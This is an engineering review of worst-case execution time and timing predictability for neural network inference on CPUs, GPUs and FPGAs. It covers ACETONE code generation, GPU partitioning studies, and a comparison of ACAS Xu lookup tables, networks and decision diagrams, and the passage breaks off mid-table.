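In *ANIRA*, Ackva and Schulz (2025) tested three libraries for running neural networks in audio effects: ONNX Runtime, LibTorch and TensorFlow Lite. An audio program has to deliver each block of sound on time, or the listener hears a gap. At 48,000 samples a second, a block of 64 samples lasts 1.3 milliseconds.

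A tool that detects operations whose duration is hard to bound monitored 50 consecutive inferences for each combination of library and network. It found such operations throughout the tests, with every library. All three libraries allocated and released memory while running. Allocation time is hard to bound because the allocator has to search for free space and may have to request more from the operating system. LibTorch also used locks, which can make it wait for another thread, and with one network it paused and opened files during the first inference.

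The first inferences were also slower in some cases. With LibTorch and a network of about 29,000 parameters, the first nine took significantly longer than average. Developers can avoid this by running the network several times before they need its output, but the memory allocation continues afterwards. Ackva and Schulz repeated each series of 50 timed runs only ten times, which provides little evidence about rare delays.

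The anira library runs inference on separate threads so that it never blocks the thread that delivers the sound. Its developers found no blocking operations in the audio thread afterwards. Inference time still varies, so anira has to delay the sound by an amount based on the longest measured inference. If a later inference takes longer, its result is not ready when the audio program needs it.

Libraries can also add a large fixed overhead. In the *CodeJeNN* tests, TensorFlow in its standard mode took 9.4 seconds for 10,000 evaluations of a network with about 18,000 parameters, or almost a millisecond each. That is more than 1,000 times the minimum time a desktop core needs for the arithmetic.

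### Why MAC counts predict time poorly

Designers often compare the speed of networks by counting their multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, found that this count can rank networks in the wrong order. They timed three small networks for recognising handwritten digits on an embedded computer with a 1.5-gigahertz processor, averaging 100 runs of each.

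| Network | Parameters | MACs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,090 | 1,185,800 | 3.3 ms |
| B | 12,650 | 616,616 | 4.0 ms |
| C | 10,336 | 125,440 | 6.0 ms |

Network C has about a ninth as many MACs as network A but took 1.8 times as long to run. It splits each large operation into smaller ones, and every extra operation involves preparing memory and rearranging data, which the MAC count doesn't include.

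Across ten larger networks for classifying images, time did not correlate with MACs. Xception spent 2.5 seconds in the convolution functions, but only about half of that was actual convolution. Most of the rest went into selecting parts of arrays and allocating memory. InceptionV4 has more MACs but spent only 0.8 seconds in these functions. On a 24-core computer, Xception was faster, taking 14 milliseconds compared with 36 for InceptionV4.

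Lee and colleagues ran everything in PyTorch, a general framework, so some of this overhead comes from the software rather than the networks. MAC counts are a more reliable guide to execution time for plain generated code, but small networks still take longer per MAC because fixed overhead makes up a larger share of their total time.

### Compiling a network to analysable C

A static analysis tool must reconstruct a program's loops and branches, which is very difficult when the program uses a large library. Pearce, Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a compiler that turns a trained network into a short C program (*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, 2020). The program contains the weights as constants, uses only loops with fixed limits and needs no operating system.

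One of their networks steers a model racing car and has 24,320 connections, each needing one MAC. The car needs a command every 100 milliseconds. One version of the network uses fixed-point numbers, which store fractions as scaled integers. For this version on a 50-megahertz Patmos processor, the analysis tool Platin gave a WCET bound of 82.8 milliseconds, so the network always meets its deadline under the tool's assumptions. With floating-point numbers, the bound was 3,235 milliseconds, 39 times as high.

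The bounds confirm that fixed overhead matters for small networks. The bound is 170 cycles per connection for the racing car's network, but about 556 for a network with nine connections.

Pearce and colleagues also compared their generated code with TensorFlow Lite on a Raspberry Pi, running each network a million times. For the racing car, TensorFlow Lite had a mean of 0.096 milliseconds and an observed maximum of 2.27 milliseconds, while the generated code had a mean of 0.98 and an observed maximum of 1.40. TensorFlow Lite was ten times as fast on average, but its slowest run took 1.6 times as long. These figures favour TensorFlow Lite because they leave out its first 100 runs, which were much slower.

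Fixed-point arithmetic made an even larger difference for a network that removes noise from speech. Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, in *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, used the NeuralCasting compiler to run this network of about 3 million parameters on Patmos. Replacing the remaining floating-point operations with fixed-point ones and lookup tables cut the execution time from 12.1 billion cycles to 28.6 million. The WCET bound was 64.4 million cycles, 2.25 times the measured time. More than half of the bound, 36.5 million cycles, comes from assuming that every data access misses the cache.

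Cerioli and colleagues conclude that the network meets its deadline. However, the bound at 80 megahertz is 0.8 seconds per short frame of sound, while speech systems with frames of this size typically need a result about every 16 milliseconds. The study shows that a network of this size can be analysed, but this processor looks far too slow for live speech.

### ACETONE

*ACETONE*, a 2022 paper from researchers in Toulouse, presents a code generator of the same name for aircraft software. Aircraft developers have to show where each part of the code comes from, that it does what the design requires, and how long it can take to run. ACETONE reads an exact description of a trained network and writes C code layer by layer, using fixed templates and arrays whose size is known in advance. Engineers can therefore trace each piece of code to a layer, check that the code's outputs match those of the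 original network, and calculate a bound on its worst-case execution time (WCET) with OTAWA, an analysis toolbox also from Toulouse.

*Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*, a 2021 presentation by De Albuquerque Silva, gives early results. The table shows four of the networks. The MAC counts are calculated from the listed layer sizes, except the first, which assumes from the benchmark's name, "regular50", that it has six layers of 50 neurons.

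| Network | MACs | WCET bound (cycles) | Cycles per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu "regular50" | 13,000 | 29,349,530 | 2,258 |
| ACAS Xu "decreasing128" | not listed | 136,677,250 | – |
| Six layers, integers, ReLU | 27,856 | 90,748,125 | 3,258 |
| Nine layers, floating point, sigmoid | 21,828 | 269,646,545 | 12,353 |

For "regular50", the generated code gave exactly the same outputs as the original network. For "decreasing128", the largest difference was 0.0046.

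The bound for "regular50" is about 750 times the minimum of 39,000 cycles for a Cortex-M4. At 100 megahertz it is 0.29 seconds, so a schedule based on it would have room for only three evaluations per second, while ACAS Xu may need hundreds. The presentation does not name the processor, but it probably lacks floating-point hardware, which would explain the high bound. Each multiplication or addition would then call a library routine with many branches, and the analysis would have to assume the slowest path through them. The racing-car network's floating-point bound on Patmos was similarly high, at about 6,650 cycles per connection.

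De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues have since made the code much faster. Their 2023 paper, *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, concentrates on convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Rewriting these layers as matrix multiplications cut measured times by 50 percent on average. Dividing the matrices into blocks that fit the caches and using vector instructions then brought an average reduction of 98 percent.

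Vector code for fast matrix multiplication is usually hard to analyse. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues made theirs predictable by controlling where the data lies in the cache. If each row of a matrix occupies exactly 256 cache lines and the cache has 256 sets, the first line of every row goes to the same set. That set has room for only two lines, so a program reading down a column keeps evicting data it still needs. Their library avoids this by padding each row to an odd number of lines, such as 257, so that the first lines of successive rows go to different sets.

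With such rules, formulas can predict the number of cache misses. They overestimated the misses by at most 0.03 percent when the program copied data into blocks, and by about 5 percent on average for the multiplication itself. The 2024 paper reports that this predictability reduced performance by 2.54 percent on average. The formulas cover only the first-level cache, because the second-level cache on the test chip replaces its contents at random. The researchers left the WCET calculation for later work.

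Blocking helps most when the program uses each weight several times. A single evaluation of an ACAS Xu network uses each weight only once, but if several samples of an intruder's position need the same network, the program can evaluate them together as one matrix multiplication and read the weights once for the whole batch.

### Spreading a network over several cores

In their 2026 extension of ACETONE, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues treat each layer as a task with its own WCET bound. A scheduling program assigns the tasks to cores before the code is generated. It can place the same task on several cores, since repeating a calculation may be faster than sending its result. To send data, a core waits until a shared array is free, copies the data into it and changes a flag. The receiving core waits for the flag to change, then copies the data out.

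The test used a network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The test network begins with two large convolutions, followed by two modules with four branches each. The branches can run in parallel, but the convolutions cannot unless the user first splits them by hand. In the four-core schedule, every core calculates both convolutions in full.

| | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
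| WCET bound, whole network (cycles) | 2.90 × 10¹⁰ | 2.68 × 10¹⁰ | 8% |
| WCET bound, parallel part | 4.81 × 10⁹ | 2.60 × 10⁹ | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 × 10⁹ | 2.22 × 10⁹ | 8% |
| Measured, parallel part | 2.72 × 10⁸ | 1.86 × 10⁸ | 31% |

The overall gain is small because the two convolutions account for 83 percent of the one-core bound. Even if the rest took no time, the bound would fall by only 17 percent.

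OTAWA cannot model the Cortex-A15 chip used for the measurements, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated the bounds for the lpc2138, a much simpler ARM chip. The bound is 12 times the measured time, but because the two figures are for different processors, comparing them neither shows how tight the bound is nor confirms that it is safe.

The percentages are not directly comparable either. On one core, the bound is about 8 to 34 times the measured time, depending on the convolution, so a division of work that keeps all four cores equally busy on one chip can leave some of them idle on the other. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues attribute the lower measured gain to cores waiting for a shared array to become free. The calculation appears to include the time for copying data and waiting for it to arrive, but not the wait for the shared array. If so, the four-core figure might be too low even for the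 simpler chip.

The measured totals also need some caution. The parallel part saved 0.86 × 10⁸ cycles, about 3.6 percent of the whole, so it does not account for the full 8 percent. Each configuration had ten measurements, and in one of them a step that joins the branches took twice as long as in the others. Copying the input took 3.4 times as long when all four cores did it at once, although each core still had the same amount of work.

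### Models whose work depends on the input

Some networks save time by stopping early on easy inputs. They have extra outputs partway through, called early exits, and stop at the first one where the confidence score is high enough. Suppose an ACAS Xu network had an exit after its third hidden layer. Reaching it would take 5,250 MACs, and calculating its five outputs would take another 250. If 80 percent of inputs stopped there, the mean would fall from 13,000 MACs to 7,050. The worst case would rise to 13,250, because the remaining inputs would need the exit's calculations as well as the whole network.

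An early-exit network needs no additional cap if its last layer always gives an answer. The WCET bound must cover the full path and every confidence test. But designs that repeat the same layers until the answer stops changing need a fixed maximum number of repetitions.

Developers can also arrange separate classifiers in a chain, where each one either answers or passes the input to the next. Casini and Buttazzo (2023) introduce work by Abdelzaher and colleagues on ordering such "I don't know" classifiers to minimise the expected time to an answer. If three classifiers take 2, 5 and 20 milliseconds, the chain can take 27 milliseconds, longer than the slowest one alone. The chain's worst-case time is bounded only if the list of classifiers is fixed and the last one must always answer.

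For a fixed image size, the network in an object detector usually does a fixed amount of work. The variation comes from the next step, which compares the many overlapping boxes the network outputs around possible objects and removes duplicates. In the worst case, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 100 boxes need up to 4,950 and 1,000 boxes up to 499,500. Some detectors also run a second network on every box, which makes each additional box take much longer to process.

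A useful bound on execution time therefore needs a cap on the number of boxes, such as keeping only the 300 with the highest scores. This may discard a real object in a crowded scene, so the designer has to consider the traffic as well as the deadline when choosing the cap. Detectors that always output a fixed number of candidates and need no step to remove duplicates avoid the problem.

Language models generate their output one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or another small unit. Each token requires another pass through the network, and the model itself decides when to stop. Each pass also takes slightly longer than the one before, because the model refers back to all the earlier tokens. A bound needs a maximum length for the input and a maximum number of output tokens. If t(k) is the longest time for a pass with k earlier tokens, P the maximum input length and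 N the maximum output length, then

total time ≤ time to read P tokens + t(P) + t(P + 1) + … + t(P + N − 1).

Some robots use similar models, called policies, to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) reports typical times, not upper bounds, for two versions of one policy on a desktop graphics card. The first version took about 100 milliseconds to produce one second of movement in 10 refinement steps. The second took about 750 milliseconds to generate the movement as a sequence of typically 30 to 60 tokens, partly because each token also required a larger part of the model.

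The first version always performs the same number of steps, so it needs no further cap if the image size and instruction length are fixed. The second needs a limit on the number of tokens. If that limit cuts off a movement before it is complete, the robot must have another safe command ready.

Policies can also avoid generating tokens one by one. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) modified a policy that generated the seven numbers of each robot command in separate passes. The new version produces eight complete commands in a single pass, which made the number of passes constant and increased the rate of commands 26-fold in their tests.

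## Neural networks on GPUs and accelerators

A single processor core can run small networks such as those for ACAS Xu, but networks that interpret camera images need far more arithmetic. ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, performs about 1.8 billion multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per image, roughly 140,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. A desktop core that completes 16 MACs per cycle at 4 gigahertz would need at least 28 milliseconds per image, and a Cortex-A15 core at least 450 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Developers therefore use hardware that performs many MACs at once, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU).

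### Why a GPU's execution time is hard to bound

A GPU contains many simple arithmetic cores in groups that NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The GPU in the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, has eight multiprocessors with 64 cores each. If every core completed one MAC per cycle at 1 gigahertz, ResNet18 would take about 3.5 milliseconds.

The main program runs on the CPU and sends the GPU a series of kernels, functions that thousands of threads execute on different data. One inference can involve hundreds of kernels, and launching each one takes a few microseconds. For a single ACAS Xu network, launching the kernels would probably take longer than doing the arithmetic on a desktop CPU core.

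NVIDIA does not publish the rules by which its GPUs choose between waiting kernels. Bakita and Anderson, in *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, worked out some of them by experiment on nine GPUs. Kernels wait in queues called streams, which programmers expect to be independent. But the streams pass through a limited number of channels, by default eight on desktop computers and as few as two on Jetson boards. In a test with nine streams and eight channels, the ninth stream had to wait until the GPU had started all the work in the first. With nine channels, all nine streams ran at the same time. Bakita and Anderson also found that three published methods for managing or analysing GPU programs relied on false assumptions, so the response-time bounds from these methods can be too low.

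Memory also causes delay, because embedded GPUs usually share it with the processor. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) measured the effect on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. While a language model ran on the GPU, typical robot tasks on the processor, such as mapping nearby obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the same tasks did not slow down. One of the language models reads about 15 gigabytes for each token it generates, while the robot tasks move at most 1.6 gigabytes per cycle. Restricting the model to 8 of the GPU's 48 multiprocessors hardly helped.

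Zhang and Ma's scheduler divides each pass through the model into groups of layers whose memory traffic is known in advance. It starts the next group only if the robot tasks have enough time to spare. In their tests, this kept missed deadlines within a target of 2 percent. That may be enough for a task that tolerates occasional misses, but it does not guarantee that any given cycle will meet its deadline.

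A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together. If a branch sends some threads one way and the rest the other, the warp executes both sides in turn. If the two sides take 40 and 60 cycles, a warp takes 40 or 60 cycles when all its threads go the same way, but 100 when they split. Rothhaupt, Meyerle and Kormann, in *FPGA-based Hardware Acceleration of Artificial Neural Network Inference*, call this behaviour non-deterministic and consider it a disadvantage of GPUs in aircraft. However, it is input-induced variation, since the same data leads to the same branches. Ordinary network layers contain few branches, so split warps matter more in later steps, such as removing duplicate boxes in an object detector.

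GPUs also reduce their clock speed when they get hot or approach their power limit. If the clock speed halves, the same kernels can take twice as long.

*COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti, 2024) measures how sharing the GPU affects an industrial network that detects and avoids drones. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, the network completed 113 inferences a second alone and 49 when a second copy ran beside it. The times of individual kernels varied far more. Fewer than 0.5 percent took more than ten times their shortest observed time, but the slowest took 1,200 times as long. At that ratio, a kernel with a shortest time of 10 microseconds would take 12 milliseconds, which is longer than an average inference when the network runs alone.

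Lesage and colleagues then allowed only one kernel to run on the GPU at a time. Their least intrusive version reduced the rate to 84 inferences a second for one copy and 26 for each of two copies. The slowest kernels still took hundreds of times as long as their shortest runs, perhaps because the copies still shared caches and driver software. The researchers had no model of the GPU that an analysis tool could use, so they treated it as a black box and relied on measurements.

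### Three ways to share a GPU

NVIDIA offers three mechanisms for running several programs on one GPU:

- The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from different programs run at the same time, with little separation between them.
- Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into partitions with their own cores and memory. It is available only on certain high-end GPUs.
- Green Contexts reserve multiprocessors for each program but leave the memory shared.

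Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared MPS, MIG and Green Contexts using six image classifiers. They tested MPS and MIG on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and MPS and Green Contexts on the much smaller Jetson Orin Nano. They ran each network alone and raised the inference rate until one inference took longer than its allotted time. They then accepted the highest rate at which three batches of 1,000 inferences finished without a timeout. The table gives these rates for four of the networks, in inferences per second.

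| Network | A100, whole GPU | A100, MIG partition | Orin Nano, whole GPU | Orin Nano, half reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 147 | 123 | 134 | 79 |
| ResNet18 | 129 | 118 | 127 | 70 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95 | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 | 33 | 18 |

In the second stage, one copy of a network ran at its highest accepted rate while a second copy gradually sped up. On the A100, MIG kept timeouts close to zero for a medium-sized network, but the large ConvNeXt network had some timeouts even under MIG when the second copy ran fast. MIG partitions share the last level of the buffer that translates memory addresses, so they are not completely isolated. The smallest networks had few timeouts under any method.

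Green Contexts reserved cores for each copy on the Orin Nano but failed to isolate the copies, because both still drew on the same power supply. With both halves of the GPU busy, the board approached its 20-watt limit and the clock dropped to about half its maximum speed. When Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the larger Orin AGX, with the clock fixed at 1.02 gigahertz and the same number of multiprocessors for each copy, timeouts almost disappeared.

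The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of partitioning. Martín and colleagues set the rates for MIG and Green Contexts inside the smaller partitions, but set those for MPS and ordinary sharing with the whole GPU available. Under MPS or ordinary sharing, two copies at full speed could therefore demand up to twice the GPU's capacity, so some timeouts under MPS may be due to overload rather than poor isolation.

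The experiment shows that MIG cannot guarantee these rates for every network, because a single timeout disproves a guarantee. It does not establish a worst case where no timeout occurred. If the runs are independent, 3,000 runs without a timeout show with 95 percent confidence that the overrun rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. At 118 inferences a second, an overrun could still occur every eight or nine seconds on average.

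### Correct outputs that arrive late

A network under heavy load can produce the right answer too late. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, measured correctness and timing separately on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. The image classifier MobileNetV2 ran on the GPU and, separately, on the CPU. The limit was 100 milliseconds per inference, as an example of a clinical device's cycle. Each condition had ten trials of 500 inferences.

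Swami measured output stability by comparing the probability the network gave each class with its value on the idle computer. A difference of more than 0.05 counted as unstable, but no difference exceeded 0.025 in any of the 107,500 inferences.

On the GPU, the mean time stayed near 10.6 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 10.9 milliseconds. The table shows the times on the CPU. The combined load included CPU work, memory use, wireless connections and disk writes.

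| Load | Mean (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| Processor 25% | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| Processor 50% | 57.8 | 115.8 |
| Processor 75% | 73.7 | 122.1 |
| Processor 100% | 70.9 | 117.0 |
| Combined | 104.0 | 165.1 |

At 25 percent load, the mean inference time was a third of the limit, but more than one inference in a hundred was already late. At ten inferences a second, that is at least one late result about every ten seconds. A test that checked only the outputs or the mean time would have missed these late results.

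These are response times, because they include time spent waiting for other programs. Giving the network a higher priority or its own processor cores might have prevented much of the delay, but Swami did not test real-time scheduling. The two versions also used different software and number formats, so the results do not show how much of the GPU's advantage came from the hardware.

The late results show that the processor version cannot guarantee its time limit. The GPU results do not prove that the GPU version can, because Swami gives no maximum, and about 50 of the 5,000 runs in each condition could exceed the 99th percentile by any amount. The network needed only about a tenth of each cycle, which may explain why up to four other GPU programs had no visible effect, whereas Martín and colleagues found timeouts with two copies running at full speed on a closely related board.

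### MultiVic: scheduling every memory transfer in advance

Hardware designers can also remove interference from the start. *Work-in-Progress* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024) proposes a processor and compiler for this purpose. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes an implementation of the processor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

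MultiVic has several worker cores, each with a vector unit and its own scratchpads, which no other worker can access. A scratchpad is a small, fast memory that holds only what the software puts there and, unlike a cache, never evicts data by itself. A separate management core controls all transfers between the scratchpads and main memory. The scratchpads have two access ports, so a transfer does not slow a worker that is computing.

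The planned compiler divides a network into pieces small enough for the scratchpads and assigns them to cores. An analysis tool calculates a WCET bound for each piece. The compiler uses these bounds and the longest possible transfer times to set a start time for every calculation and transfer.

Suppose two cores each load data for 10 microseconds, compute for at most 40 and write back results for 5. Only one transfer can run at a time. The first core loads from 0 to 10 and the second from 10 to 20, so they finish computing by 50 and 60. They write back their results from 50 to 55 and from 60 to 65, which gives a bound of 65 microseconds. If the first core finishes early, it still waits until 50 to write back, so variation in computing time does not cause jitter.

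This works because an ordinary feed-forward network moves the same data for every input. A network that stops early or skips zeros would need extra assumptions. Main memory is the only remaining source of variation in MultiVic, and the schedule must allow for its slowest access. A schedule made for a particular network can also use the memory more fully than fixed time slots for each core, which go unused when a core doesn't need them.

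Kirschner and colleagues tested the processor by multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices 100 times on each version. They kept the total computing power roughly constant, so versions with more cores had smaller vector units. The eight-core version needed a median of 729 million cycles and the 16-core version 548 million. But the wiring for 16 cores was so crowded that the maximum clock speed fell from 168 to 118 megahertz. At these speeds, the multiplication would take 4.33 seconds on eight cores and 4.65 on 16.

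The actual tests ran at 100 megahertz. Main memory does not speed up with the processor's clock, so the calculated times are probably a little optimistic. The measured variation was very small compared with the median, but it increased with the number of cores because smaller scratchpads required more memory accesses.

The multicore versions were faster than a single core with one large vector unit but took up slightly more of the FPGA. MultiVic is slow compared with ordinary processors. The multiplication requires about 1.07 billion MACs, so eight cores completed only about 1.5 per cycle. A desktop core's theoretical minimum for the same work is 17 milliseconds, about 1/250 of MultiVic's time. Part of this gap exists because the FPGA runs at a much lower clock speed than a finished chip would.

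The benchmark started each calculation as soon as the previous one finished, rather than at the fixed start times the design depends on. Kirschner and colleagues did not run a complete network or publish a WCET bound, and they left the compiler for future work. MultiVic's design offers a clear way to derive a bound, but nobody yet knows how tight it would be.

### Fixed circuits on FPGAs

Engineers can also use an FPGA to build circuits for one particular network. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) distinguishes two main designs. A dataflow accelerator has separate circuits for each layer, which pass data along a pipeline. A time-multiplexed accelerator uses the same circuits for one layer after another, which saves space on the chip.

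In a dataflow design that keeps all its data on the chip, engineers can calculate the execution time directly from the circuit. If an ACAS Xu network has one multiplier for each neuron, each layer needs one cycle per input value. That is 5 cycles for the first hidden layer and 50 for each of the next six layers, or 305 in total. At 200 megahertz this takes about 1.5 microseconds, plus a few cycles for the activation functions and for passing data between layers. The circuit can accept a new set of inputs every 50 cycles, or 0.25 microseconds. These times are the same for every set of inputs and don't depend on a cache or operating system.

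This regularity depends on the weights fitting on the chip. An ACAS Xu network needs 26 kilobytes at 16 bits per weight, but ResNet18 needs about 23 megabytes, more than most FPGAs can store. *Latency optimized Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)* (2024) uses a ready-made accelerator that exchanges data with external memory attached to the chip's ordinary processor cores. Memory refreshes and traffic from those cores can delay the network again. Storing the weights in fewer bits reduces the network's own memory traffic, but the network still depends on shared memory.

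Rothhaupt and colleagues, working with Airbus Defence and Space, implemented a small network without external memory on AMD's AI Engines, an array of small vector processors on the same chip as FPGA circuits. An inference took 15.7 microseconds in simulation, compared with 330 microseconds for TensorFlow on a laptop. But the network needs only about 2,400 MACs, which a desktop core could complete in a fraction of a microsecond, so most of the laptop's time must have been software overhead. Plain generated code would probably have narrowed or even reversed the difference. Rothhaupt and colleagues describe the system as deterministic but do not report its longest inference time.

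An FPGA may also produce slightly different outputs from the computer that trained the network. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result, and parallel hardware often adds numbers in a different order. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. For certification, developers may have to show that the installed network makes the same decisions as the one they tested.

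Fixed-point arithmetic avoids this problem because it works with integers, whose sums are the same in any order, provided they don't overflow. In *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024) tested several formats at Airbus, aiming to choose the same class as the 32-bit original for every test image. An 8-bit integer version of ResNet18 matched the original on only 85.8 percent of images, while fixed-point numbers with 10 integer bits and 13 fractional bits matched it on all of them.

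Geyer and colleagues estimated that a large FPGA could run this fixed-point version of ResNet18 1,106 times a second, compared with 243 for a floating-point version that also matched every decision. They calculated these estimates by multiplying the number of arithmetic units that fit on the chip by their clock speed, which leaves out delays for moving data. The agreement between the versions was observed in tests, not proved. Geyer and colleagues tried to bound the rounding error mathematically, but the bound was too large to be useful for a network as deep as ResNet18.

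### Speed and provable timing

The published figures, converted to MACs per second, differ widely between fast designs and those with provable time bounds. The first row uses the bound that Pearce and colleagues calculated for a racing-car network on the predictable processor Patmos.

| Hardware | Work | MACs per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patmos | Racing-car network | 0.3 million | WCET bound |
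| MultiVic, eight cores | Matrix multiplication | 250 million | Median of 100 runs |
| Orin Nano GPU | ResNet18 | 230 billion | No timeout in 3,000 runs |
| Large FPGA | ResNet18 | 2,000 billion | Calculated maximum |

The entries differ in workload and number format, so only the large gaps between them mean much. The only entry with a WCET bound is by far the slowest, at little more than a millionth of the GPU's speed. A faster chip does not necessarily shorten the slowest runs. The A100 is far more powerful than the Orin Nano, but its highest accepted rate for ResNet18 was only 2 percent higher. This is partly due to software, since Martín and colleagues optimised the networks only for the Orin Nano.

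Supporters argue that isolation can make the timing of commercial GPUs predictable enough without giving up this speed. Ali, Tong and colleagues (2024) note that giving each component its own GPU largely prevents interference but leaves much of the hardware idle. In *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, Bakita and Anderson give the example of the object detector YOLOv2, which used on average only 40 percent of one GPU's multiprocessors.

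Bakita and Anderson therefore developed a tool that assigns programs to specific parts of a GPU. They found that MPS can place two programs, each allotted half the GPU, on the same half while the other half is idle. Their tool prevents this, adds less than a microsecond of overhead and works on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. MIG, by comparison, reduced performance by 6 to 15 percent.

The tool divides the cores but relies on another method to divide the memory. *PairSight* (2026) reports that some memory-heavy operations took more than twice as long when another network ran at the same time, even though each network had its own multiprocessors. Operations that mainly involved arithmetic hardly slowed down.

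Even perfect isolation would remove only the delays that other programs cause. An engineer would still need a bound for the network running alone, and Lesage and colleagues found large variation between runs of the same kernel even when it ran alone. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) presents a way to bound the total execution time of a group of GPU kernels, with bounds up to 32.8 percent lower than those from earlier methods. The calculation needs a time bound for each kernel, which on an undocumented GPU has to come from measurements. *DARIS* (2025) reports that GPU schedulers based on WCET estimates often lose throughput or are too pessimistic.

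For aircraft, the lack of documentation is itself a problem. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), the aviation hardware standard DO-254 contains no specific objectives for commercial GPUs. A developer who wants to use one for a critical function would have to agree with the certification authority on suitable evidence. Isolation and a large time margin are more convincing when an occasional late result is harmless, as in a camera system that can use the next image. A hard deadline still requires a bound on execution time, which is easier to obtain for a network small enough to run on a simple processor or entirely within an FPGA.

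## Tables, networks and diagrams compared on ACAS Xu

The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu is small enough to run without a GPU, whether as a lookup table, a neural network or a binary decision diagram (BDD). Boniol and colleagues timed all three on random encounters. The BDD had the lowest mean and lowest observed maximum execution time on every processor, and its advisories always matched the table's. The networks' advisories often differed from the table's where a turn was due. The measurements clearly show that the BDD is fast, but they are weaker evidence that its timing is predictable.

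### Agreement with the tables

Boniol and colleagues compared the tables with five of the 45 networks that Julian and colleagues trained, one for each previous advisory. The networks matched the table's advisory for 92.3 to 98.5 percent of states where it was "clear of conflict", but for only 57.4 to 70.0 percent of states where it was a turn. An overall average would hide this weakness, because if 90 percent of states were clear of conflict, the network with the lowest score on turns would still match the table about 94 percent of the time.

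This is probably because "clear of conflict" covers large, uniform areas, which a network learns easily. The turn advisories lie in narrow areas where a small change in position can change the advisory.

These figures may exaggerate the networks' errors. The networks approximate an earlier version of the tables that had about a quarter as many states, so part of the disagreement may come from changes to the logic. The comparison also treats all mismatches alike, so a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as much as a turn in the wrong direction.

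In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million encounters for each of eight tests. In the broadest test, both aircraft flew at the same altitude with random speeds, headings and starting distances. When the intruder flew straight, the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other in about 8 encounters per million. When it turned constantly, they did so in 411 to 599 per million, depending on the turn. Sheikhi and Bak did not simulate the tables, so these results do not show how many of these close encounters the exact logic in the tables would have avoided.

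Bak and Tran searched for failures by working backwards in one-second steps from every possible near mid-air collision to find the positions that could lead to it. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. They then made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur with the original networks, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

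The BDDs copy the tables exactly, so they add no errors but reproduce any faults in the tables. Boniol and colleagues used the BDDs to check ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks. For each property, they built a diagram of the states in which the advisory would violate it. If the diagram was empty, the property held for the whole table. Of 46 checks, 10 failed, and the tables contained the same violation each time. It is unclear whether the tables or the properties are wrong.

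### Memory

One table takes 944 megabytes, and the nine networks that replace it take about 0.5 megabytes in total. Each compiled BDD covers one previous advisory and takes 1.8 megabytes for either weak turn, 2.7 for "clear of conflict" and 2.8 for either strong turn. Adding part of the table to the networks as a safety net would raise their total to at least 65 megabytes.

The BDDs are between 340 and 520 times smaller than the tables, but much of this reduction comes from leaving out the scores. A table that stored only the best advisory would need 3 bits for each of its 89.8 million states, or about 34 megabytes, which is only 12 to 19 times the size of the BDDs. Boniol and colleagues make a similar adjustment and get about 94 megabytes, or roughly one byte per state.

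The study did not test tables that store only the advisories. These would also compete strongly on speed, because each decision would need a single memory access. All five tables together would take 168 megabytes, which fits in the main memory of many single-board computers.

### The measured times

Each test used ten million random states, about 11 percent of one table. The previous advisory was always a strong right turn, so the tests covered only one of the five BDDs. The BDD ran as generated C code, and the networks ran through a C++ library called NNet. The desktop computer had an Intel Core i7 processor and ran Linux. The full table was too large for the four embedded boards.

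Boniol and colleagues also turned the BDD into a circuit on a ZCU102 FPGA. A C program running without an operating system sent each state to the circuit and read back the answer, and the times include this exchange. The table gives all times in microseconds.

| Platform | Evaluator | Minimum | Mean | Maximum | Maximum ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Table | 0.970 | 123 | 7,964 | 65 |
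| Desktop | Network | 0.009 | 1.58 | 3,010 | 1,900 |
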